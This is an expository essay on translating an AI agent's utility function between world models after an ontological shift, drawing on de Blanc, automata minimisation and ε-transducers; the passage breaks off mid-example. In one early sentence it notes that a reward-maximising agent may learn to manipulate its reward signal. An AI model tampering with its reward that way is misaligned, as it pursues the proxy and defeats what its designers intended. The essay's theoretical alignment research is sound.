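# Canonical minimal world models and the translation of values between AI ontologies

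## Translating a utility function from one world model to another

A world model is a set of internal states with rules for how actions change them and what observations they produce. An agent that plans uses its world model to predict where each action would lead. To choose an action, it also needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Designers usually write that function in the model's terms, which causes trouble when the model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state while the model contains atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all,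 its goal may be about objects that its model no longer represents.

De Blanc, who wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), called this an ontological crisis. Philosophers use "ontology" to mean the study of the nature of reality (Pärnpuu, 2016, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*), while computer scientists use it to mean the way a particular system represents reality. In the computer scientists' sense, an ontology is the set of states, variables or objects that a world model uses to describe the world, and it can change even when the world does not.

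An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal is defined over its raw inputs, which keep their meaning whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. But a goal about the environment needs translating whenever the description of the environment changes.

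### A model with finitely many states

De Blanc considers only finite-state models. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. The new state depends, possibly at random, on the action and the previous state, while the observation depends only on the current state. A model with n states has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A. Each column of Tˣ holds the probabilities of the next state given one current state, and each column of A holds the probabilities of each observation in one state.

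In his worked example, an agent starts with a model O₀ in which a corridor has four locations. The agent can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The model is deterministic, so every column of its matrices contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. In the matrix for moving right, for example, the column for location 2 has its 1 in the row for location 3. The output matrix has three rows and four columns, and its columns for locations 2 and 3 are identical because the agent sees the same thing in both. The agent's goal is to be at the right end, so its utility function U is (0, 0, 0, 1).

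Now the agent discovers that the corridor has five locations. Its new model O₁ has five-by-five transition matrices, and the list of four utilities does not fit it. Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc considers one other answer barely plausible, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor turned out longer than expected. Any other answer seems wrong. The task is to find a general procedure that gives the sensible answer without a person looking at the corridor.

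### De Blanc's map between the models

The procedure looks for a function φ that takes each state of the new model to the old one. The direction matters. U accepts only old states, so a new state must first become an old state before U can evaluate it, and the translated utility function is the composition U∘φ. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, meaning that it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then an average of old values, weighted by those probabilities:

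(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r)

Here s is a state of O₁ and r runs over the states of O₀. With four old states and five new ones, φ is a matrix with four rows and five columns.

De Blanc asks three things of φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are named or numbered. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one relabelling of states that preserves all transitions and outputs. And if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. De Blanc concedes that the second requirement may look irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to swap a model for a relabelled copy of itself. He keeps it because it is a special case of the third, which is the one that matters. He expects the models to be nearly isomorphic because both describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and hence the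 other. This is plausible for corridors but much less so for his own physics example, where two models could agree closely about temperature and share very few internal parts.

To define "nearly an isomorphism" precisely, de Blanc adds a map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. The criterion is based on bisimulation, which treats states as equivalent if they give the same outputs and move to equivalent states with the same probabilities. If the two maps are good, either model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction should be close to the one obtained by applying the new matrix T₁ˣ directly. The observations should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

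De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it equals Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two match, it grows as q gives less probability to what p makes likely, and it becomes infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For a pair of matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns, written D(P‖Q) below, and always treats the models' own matrices as the truth. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total:

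Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both observation terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version here follows the paper's verbal description. The construction requires both models to use the same actions and observations, because otherwise there would be no basis for comparing them.

### What happened in the corridor

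De Blanc searched for the best pair of maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The search stopped at several different local optima. The best map from ten runs was this:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
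| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map sends each end of the new model to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle location about evenly between the two old interior locations. Composing U with this map gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the right end keeps all the value and the agent walks there, as a person would expect.

The fit between the two models is looser than the clean utilities suggest. If the agent starts in the middle of the five locations and moves right, the new model puts it in location 4 with certainty. Going through the old model, using de Blanc's printed values, puts it in location 4 with probability 0.36 and location 5 with probability 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, and this holds at the ends. An old interior location returns to itself with probability about 0.85, but the new middle location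 does so with probability 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

None of this harms the goal in the example, because the goal is at the one place that the agent's sensors identify unambiguously. A utility function over observations, which de Blanc wanted to get away from, would have worked just as well there. But the same map translates a goal of standing in old location 3 into a value of 1 for new location 4 and 0.496 for the middle, which is defensible but not clearly intuitive. Also, since every translated value is an average of old values, no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst, however surprising the new model's contents are.

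De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of ontologies, and computationally intractable for large ones. He left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when two models use time steps of different lengths, and when states are continuous. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, given how many philosophical problems the choice of an ontology involves. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The total is the same if the old and new models trade places, so the asymmetry matters less than the commenter feared, but the paper gives no argument for this measure over others. *What’s a good ontology?* (2015) treats the paper as a preliminary attempt and says much remains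 to be learned about which changes to a model leave its answers unchanged.

### Ontology identification

Corridors have so few states that a programmer could translate the goal by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a case where nobody could. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. They know atomic physics, so they label training examples by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no carbon in it. Every outcome now scores the same under the system's most probable hypothesis, so its choices come to depend on the tiny probability it still assigns to universes that contain fundamental carbon atoms. The programmers wanted the system to work out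 that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms.

Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a system's world model correspond to a concept that people care about. Soares credits de Blanc with introducing the problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, distinguishes two sources of difficulty. The first is that programmers may not know what a substance such as diamond ultimately consists of, since our understanding of physics may change. The second is that they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's representation. According to the article, the second is likely to arise much earlier in practice, because a system will probably find a more efficient way to encode diamonds long before it revises fundamental physics.

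Arbital also has an example that no purely structural method seems able to settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Whether it counts toward the goal depends on what the goal was for, and the article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the morally relevant sense.

A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the problem in this form is an artifact of the diamond example, which encourages people to specify a model of the world by hand and then point at the diamond in it. A system that learned the meaning of a word from experience could apply the same learning process under its new physics, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would shift along with its other beliefs. This is a good objection to hard-coded tools like the one in Soares's story, but it gives no way to check that the relearned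 concept is still the intended one. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a problem.

### Models that behave the same

A change of encoding that preserves every prediction is the easier case to study mathematically. A model's behaviour is the complete relation between action sequences and observation sequences, with probabilities where outcomes are random. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, call this the interface and stress that many different world models can generate the same interface. Two models, or two states, are behaviourally equivalent if no sequence of actions and observations can distinguish them.

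Suppose the four-location corridor model gains a flag that flips at every time step and affects nothing else. The new model has eight states, two for each location, but it makes the same predictions as the four-state model when both start in matching states. Merging each pair of equivalent states yields a smaller model, called a quotient. Here the quotient is isomorphic to the original model, meaning that the two are identical except for the names of their states. A minimal model is one that cannot be reduced further, within a stated class of models, without changing its behaviour.

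Translation is trivial in the flag example. Each of the eight states maps to its merged location, and the right end keeps its value in both copies. This does not work for de Blanc's corridors because they behave differently. Three moves from the left end bring the agent to the right end in the old model but not in the new one. Merging states would not help, because each corridor is already minimal.

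When models share a behaviour, automata theory offers a stronger result than a numerical search for the best fit. Within some classes, all models with the same behaviour reduce to one minimal model, unique up to isomorphism. Two agents with differently built models could each map their states to this minimal model and translate a utility function through it, provided that the function gives equal value to any states the reduction merges. De Blanc's map depended on an optimiser, ten random starts and a choice of divergence, whereas the behaviour alone would determine the minimal model. It is unclear whether the minimal model determines how to translate what people value, and whether anyone could find it in a system that warrants concern.

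## The case for a canonical target: behaviour fixes one minimal model

Automata theory studies abstract machines that change state as they read a sequence of inputs. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to construct the smallest machine for a task using only the behaviour the task requires. Every correct machine for the task reduces to this smallest one. A version of the construction also works for world models that predict with probabilities.

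### States made from behaviour

The simplest case is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input letter. Some of its states are accepting. The automaton accepts a word, meaning a finite string of letters, if the word leads from the start state to an accepting state. Its language L is the set of words it accepts, and this is all an outsider can learn about it.

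Myhill and Nerode treated two words u and v as equivalent if, for every continuation w, uw is in L exactly when vw is in L. No later input can then distinguish u from v. The equivalence classes are the states of a new automaton. Its start state is the class of the empty word, the letter a leads from the class of u to the class of ua, and a class is accepting if its words are in L. The transitions are well defined because if u and v are equivalent, then uaw is in L exactly when vaw is in L for every w, so ua and va are also equivalent.

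No automaton for L can have fewer states than there are equivalence classes. If an automaton for L sends two words to the same state, it accepts the same continuations of both, so the words are equivalent. Inequivalent words therefore need separate states. So a finite automaton for L exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, which is the usual statement of the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

Take a machine that reads 0s and 1s and counts the 1s modulo 4, but shows only whether the count is even. It has four states:

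| State | Display | After a 0 | After a 1 | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 | E |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 | O |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 | E |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 | O |

States 0 and 2 have the same display. Input 0 leaves each state unchanged, and input 1 moves them to states 1 and 3, which also share a display. A second 1 moves those to states 2 and 0. The displays agree at every step, so no continuation separates state 0 from state 2, or state 1 from state 3. States 0 and 1 have different displays, so the empty continuation separates them. The four states therefore form two classes, {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and the minimal machine has two states, E and O. Input 1 switches between them and input 0 does nothing. Cifuentes (2026) uses a very similar example in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, where a four-state machine that alternates between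 emitting 0 and 1, and can pause, reduces to two states.

The minimal model helps with translation when a second agent has a different redundant model. Suppose the second agent counts modulo 6 and has the same display. No map between the two counters' states respects the transitions in either direction, because four 1s return only the modulo-4 counter to its start state and six 1s return only the modulo-6 counter. Yet both machines reduce to E and O. If the first agent wants the display to read even, its utility function is (1, 0, 1, 0). This gives E the value 1 and O the value 0, which becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) over the second agent's six states. De Blanc's method would have to look for the best approximate map between four states and six, whereas the translation through E and O is exact.

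If the first agent wanted the count to be a multiple of 4, its utility function would be (1, 0, 0, 0). This function would have no translation, because states 0 and 2 merge but the agent values them differently.

### The minimal automaton as a factorisation

The Myhill-Nerode theorem covers one kind of machine, but there are many kinds of world model. Category theory can show which features of the construction matter. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end can be composed. In the category called Set, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. A functor maps one category to another and preserves composition.

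Colcombet and Petrişan (2017), in *Automata Minimization*, treat an automaton as a functor. Its source category has three objects, called *in*, *states* and *out*. One arrow goes from *in* to *states*, another from *states* to *out*, and each input letter is an arrow from *states* to itself. For a deterministic automaton, the functor maps into Set, sending *in* to a one-element set, *states* to the automaton's set of states, and *out* to {0, 1}. The arrow from *in* picks out the start state, the letters become transition functions, and the arrow to *out* marks the accepting states with a 1. Running the automaton on a word means following the arrows from *in*, through the word's letters, to *out*, which gives a 0 or a 1. The automaton's behaviour is the restriction of the functor to *in* and *out*, which keeps only these results and so gives the language.

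Now fix a language L and consider every automaton that accepts it. These automata form a category too. An arrow from one to another is a function between their sets of states that preserves the start state, the transitions and acceptance. Two automata in this category are extreme:

- The initial automaton has all words as its states. It starts at the empty word, reading a letter appends that letter, and a state is accepting if the word is in L. It forgets nothing. There is exactly one arrow from it to any other automaton for L, which sends each word to the state that the word leads to.
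- The final automaton has all languages as its states, so it contains every possible behaviour. It starts at L. Reading the letter a takes a language K to the set of words u for which au is in K, and a state is accepting if the language contains the empty word. There is exactly one arrow to it from any other automaton for L, which sends each state to the language that the automaton would accept from there.

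It follows that there is exactly one arrow from the initial automaton to the final one. It sends a word w to the set of continuations that L allows after w, written w⁻¹L. Any function splits into a surjection onto its image followed by an injection, and the image here is the set of distinct languages w⁻¹L. Two words give the same language exactly when they are equivalent in Myhill and Nerode's sense. The image is therefore the set of states of the minimal automaton, which sits in the middle of the factorisation:

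all words → minimal automaton → all behaviours

For the counter, the set on the left is infinite and the set on the right is larger still, but the arrow between them takes only two values: the set of words with an even number of 1s and the set of words with an odd number.

Colcombet and Petrişan also prove that any automaton for L can be reduced to this middle object, the minimal automaton. One can discard the states that no word reaches and then merge the states with the same future behaviour, or do the merging first. Both orders give the same result, up to isomorphism.

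The proof of this lemma uses only an initial object, a final object and a factorisation system, so it is not limited to sets. A factorisation system is a rule that splits every arrow, in essentially one way, into a part resembling a surjection followed by a part resembling an injection. All three exist if the category in which the automaton takes its values has a factorisation system and is complete and cocomplete, meaning that it has all limits and colimits (general constructions that include products and disjoint unions). For machines that read words, countable products and countable coproducts (which generalise disjoint unions) are enough in place of all limits and colimits.

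One proof therefore covers several kinds of machine. If out goes to a set of observations instead of {0, 1}, the result applies to a deterministic world model such as de Blanc's corridor, with actions as letters. If the values are vector spaces over a field, the machine is a weighted automaton, whose state is a vector that each letter transforms linearly, and it too has a canonical minimum. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Subsequential transducers, deterministic machines that write output words as they read, belong to a category that is not complete. Colcombet and Petrişan show that the initial automaton, the final automaton and the factorisation still exist, and recover an older minimisation theorem by Christian Choffrut.

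Colcombet and Petrişan point out that their notion of minimality depends on which factorisation system one chooses. Nondeterministic automata have an initial and a final automaton but lack a suitable factorisation system, so the method does not give them a meaningful minimal automaton.

### Only one way to match the states

"Unique up to isomorphism" is weaker than it sounds, because several relabellings of the states might work equally well. A goal could then be assigned to the wrong state even if the relabelling fits perfectly. De Blanc did not consider this possibility.

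The modulo-4 counter shows how this could happen. Suppose two agents use identical copies of it, and nobody knows which state either copy started in. We can match each state with its namesake, or swap 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Both matches preserve every transition and every display, so behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. Translation might therefore turn the goal of reaching a multiple of 4 into the goal of reaching a number two away from a multiple of 4.

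There is only one isomorphism between two minimal deterministic automata that have start states and accept the same language. Let M and N be two such automata, and let h be an isomorphism from M to N. Then h must send the start state of M to the start state of N. Since h preserves transitions, if a word w leads from the start of M to a state q, then h must send q to the state that w leads to from the start of N. Some word leads to each state of M, so this determines h completely. In the categorical version, let r and r′ be the unique arrows from the initial automaton to M and N respectively. Then h∘r = r′, and because r is surjective, only one h can satisfy this.

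Minimality also shows that the isomorphism is unique, without relying on the start state. An isomorphism must map each state to one with the same future behaviour, and in a minimal automaton no two states have the same future behaviour. In the reduced counter, E can map only to E. So once two agents have reduced their models, the translation between them involves no choice.

Cifuentes notes that minimal weighted automata are likewise unique, up to an invertible change of coordinates. The starting vector and the transitions determine this change, because the vectors the automaton can reach span the whole space.

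### Random outcomes

Most world models predict with probabilities. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri represent these models as transducers. A transducer has a distribution over initial states and a kernel κ(y, s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s produces output y and moves the system to state s′. Together these determine the transducer's behaviour, which is the probability of every sequence of outputs given every sequence of actions. The only restriction on this behaviour is that future actions cannot affect past outputs. Rosas and colleagues prove that every such behaviour can be produced by at least one transducer, the one that stores the entire history as its state. This transducer is the counterpart of the automaton that has every word as a state.

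To shrink a transducer, one merges bisimilar states. An equivalence between states is a bisimulation if, whenever s and s′ are equivalent, the following holds for every action a, every output y and every equivalence class C:

Σ κ(y, s″ | s, a) = Σ κ(y, s″ | s′, a), with both sums over the states s″ in C

Equivalent states must therefore agree on the joint probability of the output and the next class. The definition printed in *AI in a vat* is too weak because it compares outputs and next classes separately. Suppose two states both produce 0 or 1 with equal probability and both move to class C or class D with equal probability. In the first state, a 1 always leads to C, and in the second, it always leads to D. The separate probabilities match, but an agent that saw the 1 would make different predictions in the two cases. The paper's proofs correctly condition on the output, and Cifuentes's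 definition of a reduction states the joint condition directly.

Merging bisimilar states never changes the behaviour. But two transducers with the same behaviour can reduce to different minimal models if their states are hidden and their transitions random. Rosas and colleagues obtain a single endpoint by restricting attention to predictive models, whose state carries no information about the future beyond what past observations and actions carry. They write this as

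I(Sₜ ; Yₜ, Yₜ₊₁, … | past actions and outputs, future actions) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The condition excludes models that know more than the agent could. It is a mild restriction for an agent's own model, because an agent computes its internal state from what it has sensed and done, perhaps with some private randomness, and cannot obtain advance news of the world from anywhere else.

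*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that illustrates the distinction. The environment contains one hidden bit, which the agent can either reset to the result of a fair coin toss or hold as it is. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. A model whose state is the bit itself has only two states, but it is not predictive, because someone who knew the bit could forecast the next reading better than someone who knew only the past readings.

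The agent can maintain a belief state, which here is the probability that the bit is 1. Suppose that one reading in ten is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. The belief therefore depends only on d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset. After a reset and a single reading of 1, the belief is 0.9, and the probability that the next reading is 1 if the agent holds is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After readings of 1, 0 and 1, the forecast is again 0.82, because d is again 1. After two readings of 1, it is about 0.89.

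A predictive model of this environment could store, for example, the complete history, separate tallies of 1s and 0s since the last reset, or only the belief. These three designs have different states, but if we merge the states that give the same forecasts, each design reduces to the same model, with one state for each value of d.

### The ε-transducer

The general construction follows Myhill and Nerode, with distributions in place of acceptance. Two histories of actions and outputs are equivalent if, for every future action sequence of any length, future output sequences have the same probabilities after both histories. The equivalence classes are the states of the ε-transducer. Each new action and output extend the history, and the next state is the class of the extended history. The current state, action and output therefore determine the next state. In the hidden-bit environment, the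 classes correspond to the values of d. There are infinitely many classes even though the environment has two hidden states, so a canonical model need not be small.

Rosas and colleagues prove as their Theorem 3 that the minimal bisimulation of any predictive model is isomorphic to the ε-transducer. The minimal bisimulation is the model that remains after one has merged all the states that can be merged. The theorem rests on two equalities. Let s be a state that the model can be in after a history h. Then, for any future actions,

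p(future outputs | s) = p(future outputs | s, h) = p(future outputs | h)

The first equality holds because a transducer's state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. The second holds because the model is predictive, so the state adds no information about the future beyond what the history already gives. Every state that can follow h therefore gives the same predictions as h. If we group the states by their predictions, the groups correspond one-to-one with the classes of histories.

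We still have to show that this grouping is a bisimulation. After action a and output y, every state the model might be in makes the predictions of the history h extended by (a, y), so these states are all in one group. The predictions of s determine which group that is, because they include the probability of y and the probabilities of whatever follows it. States in the same group therefore give y the same probability and move to the same group. This is the coarsest bisimulation, because bisimilar states always make the same predictions. The published proof also includes a step about entropy, which this argument doesn't need.

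Corollary 2 follows because the ε-transducer is itself predictive and every predictive model with the same behaviour reduces to it. The ε-transducer is therefore the minimal predictive model. As before, the matching of states is unique because an isomorphism preserves predictions and no two states of the ε-transducer have the same predictions.

The theorem applies even to agents that disagree about what lies behind their observations. One agent might explain its readings by a hidden bit, while another explains them by a mechanism with a dozen parts. These hidden-state models don't have to be predictive, and they may not reduce to each other. But if the two mechanisms generate the same behaviour and each agent correctly updates its beliefs about its own mechanism, each agent's belief states form a predictive model. Rosas and colleagues conclude that both sets of belief states reduce to the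 same ε-transducer, whatever world model the beliefs are about.

Several research communities had already defined versions of this object. Researchers in computational mechanics, which uses information theory to study the structure of processes, have called such classes of histories causal states since Crutchfield and Young's work in 1989. Crutchfield and Young considered processes without actions, and Barnett and Crutchfield extended the idea to processes with inputs in 2015. In reinforcement learning, Littman and Sutton proposed predictive state representations in 2001, which describe a situation by the predicted results of a set of tests. The result of a test is the probability of certain observations given certain future actions. According to Baltieri and colleagues, practical versions use a finite set of core tests, whereas the ε-transducer treats histories as equivalent only if they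 lead to the same predictions for all tests. The fact that people with such different aims defined this object is some evidence that it is a natural one, although all of them were aiming at prediction and none at values.

### Models that almost agree

The theorems so far require identical behaviour, but two trained systems will never agree on every probability, so a result that failed at the slightest disagreement would be of little use. Cifuentes instead uses an approximate homomorphism, a map between the states of two models that preserves outputs and transitions up to an error ε. These maps compose. They also preserve the models' behaviour up to an error proportional to ε, provided that the measure of behaviour gives exponentially less weight to predictions further ahead.

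Cifuentes proves that, for some classes of model, the canonical minimal model is robust to small changes in behaviour. If a finite-dimensional linear transducer (the transducer version of a weighted automaton) generates a behaviour, then every minimal linear model of a sufficiently similar behaviour maps approximately to the minimal linear model of the original behaviour. The error is at most a constant times the difference between the two behaviours. Predictive models have an analogous property for a particular distance measure, under an extra assumption, which Cifuentes considers mild, about how easily one can tell belief states apart.

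This considerably strengthens the case for a canonical target, but it does not cover every translation one might want. The constant depends on the behaviour and could be large. The "sufficiently similar" requirement also excludes de Blanc's two corridors, since each model is certain of an observation that the other rules out.

### From the theorems to alignment

The canonical model suggests an answer to the ontology identification problem. If developers state the goal over the ε-transducer, it does not matter how the agent later encodes its model, as long as the agent's predictions stay the same.

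Related arguments exist in print. Cifuentes takes the existence of a unique minimum as theoretical support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Baltieri and colleagues propose canonical models as reference targets for researchers who want to know what a learned representation stands for. Neither work goes on to the translation of values, and none of the other authors discussed so far makes that argument outright. It has to be put together from their results, and it needs six premises:

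1. The two models have the same behaviour. They must use the same actions and observations, and agree on the probabilities for every course of action, including those the agents will never take. Two accurate models of one environment meet this condition however different their designs, because there is only one behaviour to be accurate about. A change of encoding also meets it. A change of physical theory usually does not, since people adopt new theories partly because they predict different observations.

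2. Both models are predictive. This is reasonable for the internal state of an agent that updates on its own experience. Deterministic models with a known start state, such as the counters and corridors, satisfy it automatically, because the past actions determine the state.

3. Every predictive model reduces to the ε-transducer of its behaviour. This is Theorem 3 and needs no further assumption. Let φ₁ be the map from the first agent's states to the ε-transducer, and φ₂ the map from the second agent's states.

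4. There is only one way to match two copies of the ε-transducer. The preceding argument about predictions establishes this. Without it, the two agents could agree on the minimal model and still disagree about which state the goal refers to.

5. The first agent's utility function U₁ gives equal value to any states that φ₁ merges. There is then exactly one function V on the states of the ε-transducer for which U₁ = V∘φ₁, and the translated utility function is U₂ = V∘φ₂. This premise is about what people want, and no theorem about prediction can supply it. It holds for the agent that wants an even display and fails for the one that wants a multiple of 4.

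6. Somebody can find φ₁ and φ₂ in the systems concerned. The translation is well defined without this premise, but nobody could carry it out. One encouraging result is in *From monoliths to modules* (2025), where the authors prove that a model composed of minimal predictive models is itself minimal and predictive, so it may be possible to work on a large world model in parts.

If all six hold, the translation is exact. It also works between any number of agents, because each needs only a map to the ε-transducer, not one to every other agent.

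## The case against: minimality depends on what counts as a model

Each uniqueness theorem assumes a class of models, such as deterministic automata or predictive transducers, and proves that the class contains only one minimal model for a given behaviour. A sceptic can accept every theorem and still object to the choice of class, because behaviour does not determine it. Two people who choose different classes for the same behaviour may get minimal models with different numbers of states and different meanings, and some classes have no unique minimal model.

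The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a version of this worry in 1960. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since all three are present whenever the word is used. Quine argued that translators could write rival manuals that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. The counters whose states matched in two ways were a mild case of this, and reducing them to a minimal model removed the ambiguity. But those counters belonged to one class, while Quine's rival translations divide the world into different kinds of thing, which is closer to a disagreement about the class itself.

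World models with the same predictions can differ just as deeply. In the model that stores the whole history, chance enters at every step. Rosas and colleagues also construct the opposite model, which they call Sunef the prophet, after Funes, a Borges character who could forget nothing, with his name reversed. Sunef's initial state is a tree that already holds an output for every possible sequence of actions. Chance fills in the tree once, at the start, and after that the agent's actions only select a branch. No experiment could tell the two models apart, but only Sunef's state includes a fact about what the agent would have seen if it had acted differently. If someone regrets not trying another treatment on a patient, there is a definite outcome they missed in Sunef but not in the history model.

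### Smallest automata that do not match

A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. It can therefore need far fewer states than a deterministic automaton for the same language. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) reports that for every n, and every N between n and 2ⁿ, there is a language whose smallest nondeterministic automaton has n states and whose smallest deterministic automaton has exactly N.

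The same survey gives two small automata for the words over {a, b} that end in a. Both have a start state 0 and an accepting state 1. In the end-marking automaton, state 0 loops on either letter, and on an a it may also move to state 1, which has no outgoing transitions. A path therefore succeeds only if it makes that move on the last letter. In the last-letter automaton, state 1 accepts the empty word and every word ending in a, which are exactly the continuations allowed after an a. No one-state automaton accepts this language, so both automata are as small as possible, and no relabelling turns one into the other. State 1 means "the word is over" in the end-marking automaton and "the last letter was an a" in the last-letter automaton.

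A table of which continuations complete each word shows why uniqueness fails:

| Word so far | Stop here | Continue with a word ending in a | Continue with a word ending in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a | yes | yes | no |
| Anything else | no | yes | no |

Each state of an automaton covers a block of this table, made up of the words that can lead to the state paired with the continuations the state accepts. Together the blocks must cover every "yes" and no "no". In a deterministic automaton each word leads to only one state, so the table's distinct rows determine the minimal automaton, as Myhill and Nerode showed. In a nondeterministic automaton the blocks may overlap, and two blocks can cover the three "yes" entries in more than one way. The end-marking automaton covers the whole middle column with one block and the "yes" at top left with the other. The last-letter automaton covers both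 "yes" entries in the top row with one block and the remaining "yes" with the other.

The table also shows why the categorical construction can fail to give a unique minimal nondeterministic automaton. Colcombet and Petrişan put nondeterministic automata in the category of sets and relations, where the arrow from the initial automaton to the final one is the full version of this table, relating each word to the continuations that complete it. Without a suitable factorisation system, that arrow may not factor in an essentially unique way.

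Automata theorists have responded by narrowing the class until uniqueness comes back. Zetzsche, van Heerdt and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Automata via Distributive Law Homomorphisms*, list several rival canonical forms and add one of their own. They differ in which operations on quotients they build in. (A quotient here is one of the sets w⁻¹L, not a merged model.)

- The canonical residual automaton allows only states that accept a quotient. Its states are the prime quotients, meaning those that are not unions of other quotients.
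- The átomaton uses atoms, which are the smallest non-empty sets one can make from the quotients by intersection and complement.
- The minimal xor automaton combines states by exclusive or, so that two successful paths cancel out.
- The distromaton treats the quotients as elements of a distributive lattice, using unions and intersections but no complements.

The language L of words ending in a has two quotients, L itself and L together with the empty word. Both are prime, and they are the sets accepted by the two states of the last-letter automaton. The atoms of L are the empty word on its own, the words ending in a, and the words ending in b. The state for words ending in b can't be reached from the start, and removing it from the átomaton leaves the end-marking automaton. So two respectable definitions of the canonical form, one using prime quotients and the other using atoms, give the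 two rival automata, and the language gives no reason to prefer either definition.

Some of these forms come from a deterministic automaton with extra structure. *Syntactic Minimization of Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (2021) considers automata whose states have joins, which behave like unions. The minimal automaton of this kind is unique, and keeping only the states that are not joins of others yields the canonical residual automaton. Zetzsche and colleagues prove a more general result: under a condition on the language, a canonical automaton has the fewest states among all the "closed" automata for it. But their definition of "closed" depends on two algebraic structures that someone still has to choose.

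A canonical form may not be the smallest model. *Theory of Atomata* (2011) defines an automaton as atomic if each of its states accepts a union of atoms. Residual automata, átomata and all deterministic automata are atomic. For some languages, the smallest nondeterministic automaton is smaller than any atomic one, so someone who cares only about memory would have to give up all of these forms.

This failure of uniqueness is perhaps not the most worrying one for value translation, because an agent's world model normally assigns probabilities to outcomes rather than only recording whether some path exists. Uniqueness also fails for models with hidden states and random transitions, which are closer to the models people use.

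### Where merging stops

Rosas and colleagues use a robot that handles a deck of cards to illustrate how multiple world models are possible. At each step the robot sees the colour of the top card, then either moves that card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. We can work the example by hand if the deck has one red card and one black card and starts shuffled.

A model of the deck itself needs two states, red on top and black on top. Moving a card switches between them, and shuffling leads to each with probability one half. A model of what the robot can know needs a third state, for when the order is unknown. Shuffling leads to that state, and seeing one card settles the order of both. The two models have the same behaviour. Neither contains a pair of bisimilar states, so the reduction procedure cannot shrink either by merging, and the three-state model is a local minimum even though a smaller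 model with the same behaviour exists.

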